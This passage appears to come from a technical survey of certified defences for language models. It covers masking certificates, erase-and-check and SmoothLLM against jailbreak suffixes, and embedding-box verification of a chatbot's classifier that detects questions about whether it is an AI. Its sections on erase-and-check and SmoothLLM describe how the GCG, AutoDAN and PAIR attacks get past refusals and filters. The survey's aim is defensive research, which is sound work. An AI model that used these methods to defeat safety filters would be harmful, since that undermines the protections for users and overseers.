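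*MaskPure* (2024) reports that an earlier method, RanMASK, classified 91.1% of AG News texts correctly with 90% of words hidden, and certified a median of five changed words. These certificates are slightly too generous. RanMASK assumes that masked copies in which a changed word is visible were classified correctly before the change about as often as the other copies, but an attacker can choose words for which that rate was higher.

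Hiding words keeps every other word in its place, so the count covers replacements but not insertions, which lengthen the text. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random words instead. Deleting an inserted word restores the original text, so the method can also certify insertions and deletions. CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK and certified larger sets on four of five datasets. The exception was AG News, whose texts average only 38 words, so losing the word order matters more. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the masking count to search engines, where an attacker edits a page to raise its rank.

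Other methods use random synonyms as noise, which keeps the text readable. *CluCERT* (2025) hides some words and fills the gaps with similar ones. But these replacements still depend on the words the attacker chose, so the simple count no longer applies. An earlier method, SAFER, had to connect many unrelated words through chains of synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unchanged texts fell from 96% to 82%.

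### Erase-and-check

Chatbots normally refuse harmful requests, but some attacks get past this by appending a string of apparently meaningless tokens. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, protect against every such suffix of up to d tokens. The protected set for a harmful request P is

{P + α : α has at most d tokens}.

The erase-and-check method uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to the last d. If the filter labels any of these versions as harmful, the system rejects the prompt. When the suffix has at most d tokens, one of the versions is P, the harmful prompt without the suffix. The system therefore rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter labels P as harmful, whatever the suffix contains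 and however the attacker found it.

The proof extends the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests to the same requests with any suffix of length up to d. That rate is therefore also the certified detection rate, and measuring it requires no attacks. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a small trained classifier, DistilBERT, detected all of 120 held-out ones. With 120 successes out of 120, the failure rate on new requests from the same source could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

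Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts would certify much less, never covering a suffix longer than d/2. Erase-and-check instead rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one version of it. It can use this stricter rule because users have little reason to disguise a safe request as a harmful one. But a safe prompt then has to pass every check. A filter might reject "How do I kill a Python process?", for example, because one shortened version is "How do I kill". With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. These prompts came from ChatGPT and include harmless-sounding questions such as "How does solar energy work and what are its advantages and disadvantages?", so safe requests that sound dangerous could produce more false alarms.

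The running time depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Checking for a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 runs of the filter. If the added block can be anywhere in the prompt, the method must try every starting point, which took 0.3 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the added tokens can be scattered, it must try every combination of tokens to remove. A 20-token prompt has 60,460 versions with up to six tokens missing, and checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on average.

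Kumar and colleagues also tested faster variants that skip most of the checks and have no guarantee. Attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens could reduce the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts raised the rate above 90%. That result applies to the attacks they ran, whereas the 92% and 100% rates hold for any suffix within the limit.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

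*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fragility of adversarial suffixes. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fraction q of the characters in each, and runs the chatbot on all of them. A judge program classifies each response as harmful or not, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority.

The certificate assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is then roughly the probability that at least k of the random changes fall in the suffix. For example, if a prompt has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and q (the share of characters changed) is 10%, each copy has 16 changed characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, one copy defeats the attack with probability 0.78, and a vote over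 ten copies does so with probability 0.99.

The protected set therefore consists of suffixes that satisfy the assumption, and one cannot tell from the prompt whether a new suffix does. If an attacker finds a suffix that still works after random changes, that suffix is outside the set. Erase-and-check, by contrast, makes an assumption only about the suffix's length.

In tests, the method worked well against GCG, the attack that inspired it, which searches for a suffix automatically. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, but both rates fell below 1% when the defence used more than six copies and random character swaps. A version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better. However, every answer requires N runs of the chatbot, and the noise makes it less accurate. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 70.3% with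 20 copies and 5% of characters changed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks survive as more characters change. Success did not drop to zero at any k. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, it followed the curve

0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3%. They describe the original assumption as overly conservative, but assuming that attacks always fail beyond k overstates the protection. Their replacement, "(k, ε)-unstable", allows an attack to succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. In their worked example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05, the curve then gives k = 6, and ten copies are enough for a certified success rate of at least 95%.

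In that example, the formula gives each copy a 93% chance of defeating the attack, so two copies would bring the certified rate to 99.5%. This rate is too optimistic because the curve is an average over many attacks, while the definition requires the limit ε to hold for each suffix separately. Suppose 5% of suffixes survived every random change and the rest always failed. The attacks' average success rate would still be 5%, but no number of copies could raise the defense's success rate above 95%, because voting would not stop the resistant suffixes. The value of ε also comes from known attacks on two models with 7 billion parameters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that it may not carry over to others and recommend measuring it again for each deployment.

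### Random ablation for chatbots

Masking could in principle provide a guarantee without any assumption about the suffix. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly hide some of the user's tokens but leave the chatbot's fixed instructions intact. They fine-tune Llama 3 8B to recognize harmful requests from the remaining tokens, then take a majority vote between refusing and complying. The guarantee is meant to cover every prompt that differs from the original in at most R user tokens.

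They report that showing 70% of the tokens reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, with an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens. The drop in success rate was measured and may well be right, but the certified radius depends on a theorem whose stated condition is weaker than the one its proof derives.

Let ρ be the share of selections that contain no changed token, and p the share that lead to a refusal before the attack. The proof requires p − (1 − ρ) > ½, the same condition as in Levine and Feizi's work, but the theorem requires only p > 1 − ρ. If the model sees 70% of the tokens and one token changes, ρ is 0.3. The theorem then requires p above 0.7, while the proof requires p above 1.2, which is impossible. A model that refuses every harmful request unless it sees a certain trigger word is a counterexample to the theorem. Before the attack, p is 1. After the attacker replaces one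 token with the trigger, 70% of the selections include it, so the majority complies.

The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius that the proof's condition allows for any model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens shown | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
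| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Some of the reported radii are larger than even the theorem as stated allows. As in Gaussian smoothing, the number of samples limits the radius, and the limit here is seven tokens when the model receives 70% of the input tokens.

The corrected method can still certify a few changed tokens if the model receives very little of the prompt. A deployer could avoid the poor exam results by answering from the full prompt and using the masked copies only to decide whether to refuse. But six replaced tokens are far fewer than the 20 in a typical GCG suffix, and the proof does not cover adding tokens, as a suffix does.

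### Edit distance and meaning

Inserting the single word "not" into "I would recommend this film" reverses its sentiment. A certificate that covers one inserted word would prove that a sentiment classifier gives both sentences the same label, and so mislabels one of them. The masking certificates have the same problem because they cover replacing "good" with "bad". They are better suited to classifying news by topic, because an article about football is usually still about football after any five words change.

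Synonym lists exclude "not" and most antonyms, so fewer substitutions reverse a sentence's meaning, but the listed synonyms don't fit every context. One of Huang and colleagues' counterexamples changes "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution", which hardly anyone would write. The network's error on that sentence is weak evidence of how it handles real reviews.

A bigger problem is that no limit on the number of edits produces a set containing all the paraphrases of a text and nothing else. "Can I take ibuprofen after a glass of wine?" and "Does having had one merlot rule out Advil?" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, so turning one into the other takes nine word edits. Replacing "glass" with "bottle" takes one edit and may change the right answer. Any limit high enough to include the merlot question also lets an attacker replace the whole original question with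 an unrelated one.

The edit set suits suffix attacks, just as a small norm ball suits faint pixel noise. The attacker leaves the harmful request intact and adds tokens to it, so the attacked prompt is in the set by definition. Kumar and colleagues note that the set includes prompts made by AutoDAN, which adds natural-looking text and can get past filters that search for gibberish. Some suffixes make a request harmless, for example by telling the chatbot to ignore it and talk about tulips. Erase-and-check rejects these prompts too, but the only harm is an unnecessary refusal.

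Sets of small edits no longer match the attack when an attacker rewords the request itself. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore separates token-level from prompt-level attacks and seeks a defence against both. Erase-and-check gives no guarantee for a reworded request unless its filter also recognizes the new wording. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to rephrase requests. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's prompts survive character changes better than GCG's, presumably because a persuasive sentence remains persuasive despite a few typos.

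## Regions of embedding space that stand for paraphrases

A sentence encoder may place the merlot and ibuprofen questions close together even though they share no words. The encoder is a network that turns a whole text into one vector, trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A region of this embedding space could therefore contain paraphrases that a few edits would never reach. Because the region is a set of vectors, a verifier made for boxes can work with it.

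*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) applies this idea to a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks. Lawmakers have proposed making such disclosure compulsory. Users can ask in many ways, such as "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?" A small classifier screens each message for this question so that the system can ensure a truthful reply. The aim is to prove that the classifier recognizes the question in every phrasing.

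### From one sentence to a box

The method has five steps:

1. Write variants of a sentence. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", a program deletes or repeats a word, reorders words, negates a verb, or changes a verb's number or tense. Other versions of the method add typing errors or have a language model rewrite the whole sentence.
2. Embed the original and its variants. The encoder, a version of Sentence-BERT with 22 million parameters, produces 384 numbers per sentence. A standard compression reduces these to 30.
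3. Rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, then draw the smallest box that contains all the vectors.
4. Train the classifier on the box. A search looks for the point in the box where the classifier does worst, and training corrects its answer there.
5. Run a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the box.

The rotation makes the box fit more tightly. Suppose three variants have the vectors (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3). Without rotation, the box is a square with sides of 0.2, and most of it is empty. After a rotation of 45°, the box shrinks to a line segment that passes through all three points.

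The convex hull is even tighter, containing only the vectors and their weighted averages. Casadio and colleagues rule it out because computing its faces takes time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, a verifier that accepts linear constraints can work without the faces. It can take the weights as inputs and constrain them to be non-negative and sum to 1, while an extra layer in front of the classifier computes the weighted average of the vectors.

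*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) is a Python library that implements these steps and passes its queries to existing verifiers. Users can replace any component, such as the encoder or the program that generates the variants.

The verifier receives only the classifier and the box. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,200 parameters, the same size as the sentence classifiers in the verification competition. The encoder has about 5,000 times as many parameters, and the ANTONIO paper explains that encoders of this type are too large for current verifiers. The proof therefore shows that the classifier answers "yes" throughout the box, but not which sentences the encoder places there. A single typing error could move a question out of the box without invalidating the proof.

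As with the certificates for CLIP, anyone who has embedded a new message can classify it directly, so the proof is useful only for messages that nobody has seen yet.

### Two sides of the embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of embedding space and the sentences it is supposed to represent. The mismatch arises partly because texts are discrete and a box is continuous, so most points in the box match no sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, but a sentence and its six variants supply only seven vectors. As with the boxes around word vectors, an error at a point that matches no text can make the proof fail.

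There is also no general way to turn a vector back into the text it came from, so nobody can read the list of 30 numbers that a verifier returns as a counterexample in a box of embeddings. When the counterexample is an image, a person can look at it and decide whether it is a plausible photograph or static.

The region may also contain sentences with a different meaning. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, the chatbot Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the user is talking to a human. If the encoder places the rephrased sentence in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

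How much this matters depends on what the region stands for. A chatbot that discloses its identity when nobody asked is only a little odd. But if a verified region is supposed to contain only safe requests, any dangerous request that falls inside it is certain to pass the filter.

### Three measures

Casadio and colleagues propose reporting three numbers for a collection of regions:

- Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier completes a proof.
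- Generalisability is the share of a chosen set of test sentences whose vectors lie in at least one region.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class.

Generalisability estimates coverage, and its reliability depends on the test sentences. If they are all lightly edited copies of known questions, a high value is weak evidence that the regions cover questions worded entirely differently.

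Embedding error measures one part of validity. It leaves out points that match no sentence, which is reasonable once a proof has succeeded, because no user can send such a point. But a region with one wrong sentence counts the same as a region with a hundred. Testing more sentences can raise the error but never lower it, so an embedding error of zero on a short list is weak evidence that the regions are valid.

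Verifiability does not measure coverage or validity. Like the guard model that calls everything safe, a classifier that always answers "yes" would get a perfect verifiability score on regions for the disclosure question.

### Small cubes against boxes around variants

The experiments use two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences, half of which call for disclosure if the ambiguous ones are included. The other dataset has 2,917 queries from Reddit, and the classifier has to recognize the 1,417 medical ones so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice.

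The table compares cubes around single sentences with boxes around a sentence and its variants. For R-U-A-Robot the variants are word edits, and for the medical queries they are rewrites by Polyjuice, a language model trained to alter sentences. "Proved" is the verifiability of a classifier trained on the same kind of region, and "captured" is generalisability.

| Region | R-U-A-Robot: proved | Captured | Medical: proved | Captured |
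|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 98.2% | 2.0% | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 18.5% | 38.5% | 62.6% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around variants | 45.1% | 47.7% | 82.2% | 28.7% |
| One box around the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |

The small cubes are easy to verify, but for the medical queries they contain only 10 of 11,209 test sentences. The ANTONIO paper calls proofs about such regions "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". The largest box is hard to verify, and even it misses about half of the test sentences, partly because Casadio and colleagues trimmed it to exclude sentences of the other class.

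The boxes around variants do better than the larger cubes, but their advantage in coverage is limited to R-U-A-Robot. On the medical queries, the boxes capture 3,222 test sentences and the cubes 3,194, although the average box has 200 times the volume of a cube.

The figures for proofs are also harder to compare than they look. Casadio and colleagues note that the R-U-A-Robot boxes and the larger cubes have similar average volumes, and conclude that a region's shape, as well as its size, affects verifiability. But doubling every side of a 30-dimensional box multiplies its volume by about a billion, so a few large boxes determine the average. Most of the boxes may be far smaller than the cubes, which would make them easier to verify whatever their shape.

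A larger problem is that the 47.7% for R-U-A-Robot counts test sentences captured by any box, but the verifier proved only 45.1% of the boxes. If proved and unproved boxes capture sentences at the same rate and rarely overlap, the proofs cover about 22% of the test sentences. The share could be lower, because larger boxes capture more sentences and are harder to prove.

The test sentences for R-U-A-Robot are also not paraphrases in the usual sense. A program made them by applying 11 kinds of change to the known questions. Five are typing errors, which produce sentences such as "Are you a ronot?", and six are the same word edits that define the boxes. None of these changes turns "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?" The medical test set includes rewrites of whole sentences, but they come from Polyjuice, which also generated the variants that define the boxes.

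### What training changes

Adding the rewrites to the training data made the medical boxes harder to verify. The complete verifier Marabou proved 62% of them for a classifier with ordinary training, but only 38% after Casadio and colleagues added the rewrites. Training on the worst point in each box raised the share to 82%. All three classifiers were between 93% and 95% accurate on the test set. The proofs therefore depend heavily on how the classifier behaves in the empty space between sentence embeddings, which test accuracy does not measure.

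Casadio and colleagues conclude that this training works because it uses knowledge of meaning. Their results support this better for the medical queries than for R-U-A-Robot. Marabou proved 66% of the medical boxes for a classifier trained on plain cubes and 82% for one trained on the boxes. For R-U-A-Robot, it proved 12% with ordinary training, 42% with plain cubes and 45% with the boxes, so most of the gain came without any knowledge of meaning.

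The choice of verifier matters too. On the medical boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 88%, while the incomplete verifier ERAN proved 57%.

In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues combined typing errors, word edits and rewrites by Vicuna. Training on the resulting boxes raised the classifier's recall, the share of disclosure questions it recognizes, from 91% to 99% on the original test questions and from 72% to 95% on altered ones. But its precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, fell from 96% to 85%. If half the test questions are disclosure questions, as in the whole dataset, the false alarm rate rose from about 4% to 17%.

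With a larger encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, recall reached 99.8% but precision fell to 60%. This classifier would output "yes" for about two thirds of the messages that don't contain the question. Casadio and colleagues accept false alarms because an unnecessary disclosure breaks no law, but the training has moved this classifier a long way toward always outputting "yes".

### Variants that ask something else

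A box can contain a sentence that isn't a paraphrase, because one of the variants used to define it may have changed the question. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewrites for R-U-A-Robot and judged that 20% and 24%, respectively, no longer belonged to the original's class. Their agreement on which ones was low, partly because it is often unclear whether a question calls for disclosure. One of the medical rewrites also changed the meaning, turning "Where did my period go??" into "I seem to have misplaced my period."

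If each rewrite has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then about 67% of boxes built from five rewrites contain at least one wrong sentence.

Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad variants by discarding those whose embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original. This kept 67% of Vicuna's rewrites of the disclosure questions with the small encoder, and 79% to 82% with two larger ones. The filter can remove rewrites that the encoder places far from the original, but not sentences with a different meaning that it wrongly places nearby, because the same encoder supplies the similarity score. The filter may also discard good paraphrases that the encoder places too far away, which reduces coverage. Human checks avoid this circularity, but they require deciding first what counts as a paraphrase.

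### Five paraphrases and two attention heads

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a region from paraphrases at the level of tokens, so the proof can include part of the language model itself. The paper studies attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much each token draws on the others. Researchers often describe a head's role from its attention on individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues want to prove that the attention pattern holds for every input in a set.

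They take five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. Let xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the vector of the token at position t in paraphrase i, and x̄ₜ the average of the five vectors at that position. The region is

Zₜ = x̄ₜ + Σᵢ αᵢ (xₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ − x̄ₜ), with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

Setting α₁ to 1 and the others to 0 gives the first paraphrase. Non-negative values that add up to 1 give the weighted averages, so the region contains the convex hull, but it also extends well beyond it. If one coordinate has the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in the five paraphrases, it ranges from −0.3 to 0.9 in the region, which is three times as wide. Setting α₁ to −1 gives the mirror image of the first paraphrase on the other side of the average, which probably corresponds to no text.

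The equal-length requirement excludes most paraphrases. The formula can combine "Are you a robot?" and "Is this a machine?" if every word is one token, but "Am I speaking with a person?" is too long. Even when the lengths match, the formula pairs tokens by position rather than meaning, so it blends "you" with "this".

In the first layer of BERT-tiny, a transformer with 4.4 million parameters, the score that determines attention is a quadratic function of the token vectors. The difference between two tokens' scores is therefore a quadratic function of the five α values, which the method bounds term by term. Suppose that a rival token's score minus the leading token's score is

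−0.9 + 0.3α₁ − 0.2α₂ + 0.1α₁².

This is at most −0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the leading token stays ahead of that rival everywhere in the region.

Zhang and colleagues compare this region with a small box that allows every coordinate to change by 0.002. That is about 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary, so the box cannot contain a change of even one word. The paraphrase region is up to 3,500 times as wide. On the small box, both of the layer's heads passed every check, and nothing distinguished them. The table shows the ranges over three sets of five paraphrases:

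| Property over the paraphrase region | Head 0 | Head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same token provably gets the most attention | 43–57% | 0–57% |
| Chosen tokens provably get at least 20% of the attention | 71% | 14–71% |
| Width of the range for entropy (how evenly attention is spread) | about 0.68 | 0.88–1.41 |

The first head is more stable overall, which the small box could not have shown. But the evidence is weak, because all the percentages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that each set has seven token positions and the heads differ by only a few. On at least one set, the second head matched the first head's best result for the top token. A failed proof also doesn't show that a paraphrase changes the attention, since a mirror image or loose bounds may have caused the failure.

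These results certify attention weights in the first of BERT-tiny's two layers, not the model's final classification of a film review as positive or negative. That classification could change even if a head in the first layer kept attending to the same token. Zhang and colleagues verify the final outputs of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, but only over small boxes that contain no other wording of the input.

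### Whether known paraphrases predict unknown ones

A proof over a region that encloses known paraphrases covers an unseen paraphrase only if that paraphrase's embedding lies in the region. This is extremely unlikely for the region Zhang and colleagues use. Its five directions add up to zero, so it has at most four dimensions, while the embedding space has 896 (seven tokens with 128 numbers each). A sixth paraphrase would have to match some combination of the first five exactly. Zhang and colleagues report no test on unseen paraphrases.

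The boxes of Casadio and colleagues have some thickness in all 30 dimensions, so new sentences can land in them. As a rough estimate, suppose a box spans k paraphrases, and a new one is drawn independently from the same distribution as they were. The new one lies between the lowest and highest earlier values on a given axis with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 75% for seven paraphrases. If the 30 axes were independent, it would land inside the box with probability 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. Raising that to 50% would take 87 paraphrases, or about 1,100 in the encoder's original 384 dimensions.

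Real coordinates are not independent, and a sentence may land in a box built around a different question, so the actual chances can be much better than the calculated ones. The calculation still shows why a handful of paraphrases is a poor basis for a box, and why compressing the embeddings improves coverage. But compression also discards information that might have kept out sentences with other meanings.

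Measuring coverage requires paraphrases that were not used to build the regions or to train on them. Other people or another model should write them, free to change any of the words, and human judges should confirm that they still ask the same question. Coverage is the share of these paraphrases that fall in regions with a completed proof. Testing near misses, such as questions about robots that don't ask whether the chatbot is one, would show how often the same regions contain questions with a different meaning.

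Even a good result would be less informative about average performance than an ordinary test. The classifier is correct on every paraphrase in a proved region, so the share of paraphrases that these regions cover cannot exceed its accuracy on the same paraphrases. The proof offers extra protection against a user who searches for a wording that fails, but that user can also search outside the proved regions. With coverage of around 22%, even for typing errors and word edits, most wordings would be outside them.

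## Whether verifiers can handle a language model

The classifier that recognized disclosure questions had about 4,200 parameters, and the proof did not cover the language model that embedded the questions. Suppose someone found the ideal region of embeddings, containing every wording of the ibuprofen question and nothing else. To prove that a chatbot answers all of them safely, a verifier would still have to propagate that region through a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

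### Why transformers are hard to bound

A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one per token. Each attention head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from every token's vector. The score that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the number of coordinates in a query. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ),

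and the head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ sᵢⱼ vⱼ.

An attention score in GPT-2 adds up 64 products of a query coordinate and a key coordinate, and both factors vary with the input. Suppose a query coordinate is 1 + α and a key coordinate is 1 − α, with α between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 1 − α², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only each factor's range, 0.5 to 1.5, so it returns 0.25 to 2.25, which is eight times as wide. Linear bounds are also inexact, because they enclose a curved surface between two planes. Splitting the input range into pieces helps less than it does for a ReLU, because a product stays curved however small the pieces are.

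Attention weights sum to 1, and a verifier loses precision if it ignores this. Suppose the bounds on three weights are 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.55 and 0.1 to 0.3. Taken separately, these bounds allow the second weight to exceed the first. But given the sum, the second weight can be at most 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is below the first weight's minimum of 0.5.

Transformers also divide each token's vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates. If the bounds allow a standard deviation close to zero, the bounds on the quotient can become extremely wide. Zhang and colleagues found that plain intervals on BERT-tiny became about 10¹⁵ wide at this step.

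Each layer's error widens the ranges that enter the next layer. Zhang and colleagues made the input range of a two-layer test model ten times as wide. The output range grew from 0.88 to 2,767 when their method did not use the constraints from softmax and rescaling, and from 0.49 to 8.9 when it did.

Generated text is also harder to verify because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. If the chatbot always picks the most probable token, and the verifier proves that this token is the same for every prompt in the region, the second step starts from the same region plus one fixed token. Without that proof, the verifier has to consider every token that might come first. If the proof succeeded 92% of the time at each step, independently of the others, it would succeed at every step for only about 19% of 20-token answers. A chatbot that picks tokens at random can give different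 answers even when the prompt is fixed.

### From sentiment classifiers to GPT-2

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verifier for transformers. It extended linear bounds to attention, and on sentiment classifiers these were much tighter than interval bounds. In 2021, DeepT used zonotopes, which are shapes defined by a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move. According to Zhang and colleagues, both methods approximate the products in attention with linear terms.

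Changing the network is another option. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied transformers that use sparsemax, a function similar to softmax but without exponentials. This let them compute the exact limit of a network's robustness with an optimization solver. They applied this method to a system that warns drivers who drift out of their lane, and found that transformers were not always more robust than plain networks.

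Recent work still concentrates on encoders, which read a text and classify it. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) searches for the largest distance ε within which an encoder's answer provably stays the same, and suggests that this can remove concern about synonym substitutions within that distance. This helps only if synonyms lie that close together, and the boxes that Zhang and colleagues verified for BERT-tiny were too small to include any word change.

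General-purpose tools offer limited support for transformers. To run α-CROWN on BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues had to rewrite the softmax and replace the activation function. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends the group's verification tool to video and graph networks, but the tool's list of supported layers does not include attention.

### What the GPT-2 results establish

Zhang and colleagues, whose region around five paraphrases covered attention in a single layer, also verified the outputs of two complete models, BERT-tiny and the 124-million-parameter text generator GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The input set is a box in which every coordinate of every token vector may change by up to ε. A certificate means the sentiment label stays the same for BERT-tiny, or the most probable next token stays the same for GPT-2. The table also shows how many texts withstood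 an attack, which is the most that a sound verifier could certify.

| ε | BERT-tiny: certified | Withstood attack | GPT-2 small: certified | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 40% | 90% |

The tests used 100 texts for BERT-tiny and 50 for GPT-2, and took 0.7 and about 22 seconds per text.

GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, too many for the full calculation, so the method applies that calculation only to the 20 most probable tokens. For the rest, it uses a cruder bound based on how far the network's last hidden vector can move. At ε = 0.002, 40% of the texts passed both checks. Zhang and colleagues inferred that 90% passed the check on the top 20 tokens. The attack failed on 25 texts that the verifier could not certify, and they assumed that all 25 had failed only the cruder check.

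These certificates do not come from bounding one layer after another. The method treats the whole network as a single function and computes how fast its output changes with each input coordinate at the original text. Let m be the amount by which the leading token's score exceeds a rival's. The leading token stays ahead throughout the box if

m − ε Σⱼ |∂m/∂xⱼ| − R > 0,

where R is a limit on the error from treating the network as linear. If m is 1.5 and the middle term is 0.6, the proof works as long as R is below 0.9.

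A proof requires the largest error anywhere in the box, which has thousands of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate R from 30 sampled points and multiply the result by a safety factor. They estimate the movement of GPT-2's last hidden vector similarly, from 20 points. With a factor of 1.5 for that estimate, two GPT-2 certificates were false, because an attack changed the predicted token. Raising the factor to 2 removed both false certificates, and the attacks then contradicted no output certificate across 450 combinations of text and ε. But they chose the new factor after seeing those failures and tested it on the same texts.

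They nevertheless call all their certificates sound. They argue that a proven limit on the linearization error also exists, and that the sampled estimate is at most 1.33% of that limit in a small test model. This does not support the claim, because an estimate so far below the proven limit may be smaller than the actual error. To guarantee the result, the method would have to use the proven limit itself.

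Some of the paper's results on attention contradict its method's soundness. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the method certified that chosen tokens keep a minimum share of the attention in 85.4% of 480 queries at ε = 0.005. An attack left that property intact in only 44.8% of the 480. If both figures refer to the same property, at least 195 certificates are false. Zhang and colleagues write that the attack succeeds on queries their method certifies, yet they present the higher certified share as an advantage.

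Verification of attention also becomes less precise with depth. At ε = 0.001, the verifier proved that the most-attended token stayed the same in 70% of queries in the first layer of GPT-2 small, 48% in the second and 27% in the third, although the figure for the third comes from a single text. The attacks failed to change the token in 73%, 78% and 63% of queries, respectively. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the same query in the second of 24 layers took about 2,700 seconds per text. The verifier succeeded in 41% of cases at ε = 0.0005 and 13.5% at 0.001, while the attack failed in at least 83% at either setting.

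### Splitting the work across processors

Verification can also run out of memory, since bound propagation normally keeps the network and its bounds on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) took two techniques used to train large models and adapted them to the software behind α,β-CROWN.

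The first technique, tensor parallelism, divides the calculation within each layer. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, using two processors reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But the method uses intervals for some intermediate neurons to avoid constant communication between processors, which loosens the final bounds. Compared with a single processor, the bounds differed by up to 6 for a digit classifier with four layers and by almost 800 for one with six. They remained sound, but for the deeper network they were probably too loose to be useful.

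The second, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each processor keeps half the weights and fetches the rest of a layer when needed, so the bounds are identical to those from one processor. This reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% for wide networks. It saved almost no memory once the verifier began splitting the problem into pieces, because α,β-CROWN stores adjustable slopes for every neuron in every piece. For one digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes.

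The only transformer in these tests was an image classifier with about 75,000 parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of GPT-2 small. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used at most two processors and say the next step is to divide the slopes. That would relieve the memory problem but would not tighten the bounds through attention.

### Checking a model from the outside

Running a model on inputs takes much less effort than analyzing its layers, but it cannot prove that the model is safe on every text in a large set. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) state in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier with only black-box access needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of the set. They give no proof, but the reason is simple. Suppose the verifier has tried every text but one. A second model could give the same answers to all those texts and a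 dangerous answer to the remaining one. The verifier would have the same evidence about both models, so if it is sound, it cannot approve either. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, too many to test.

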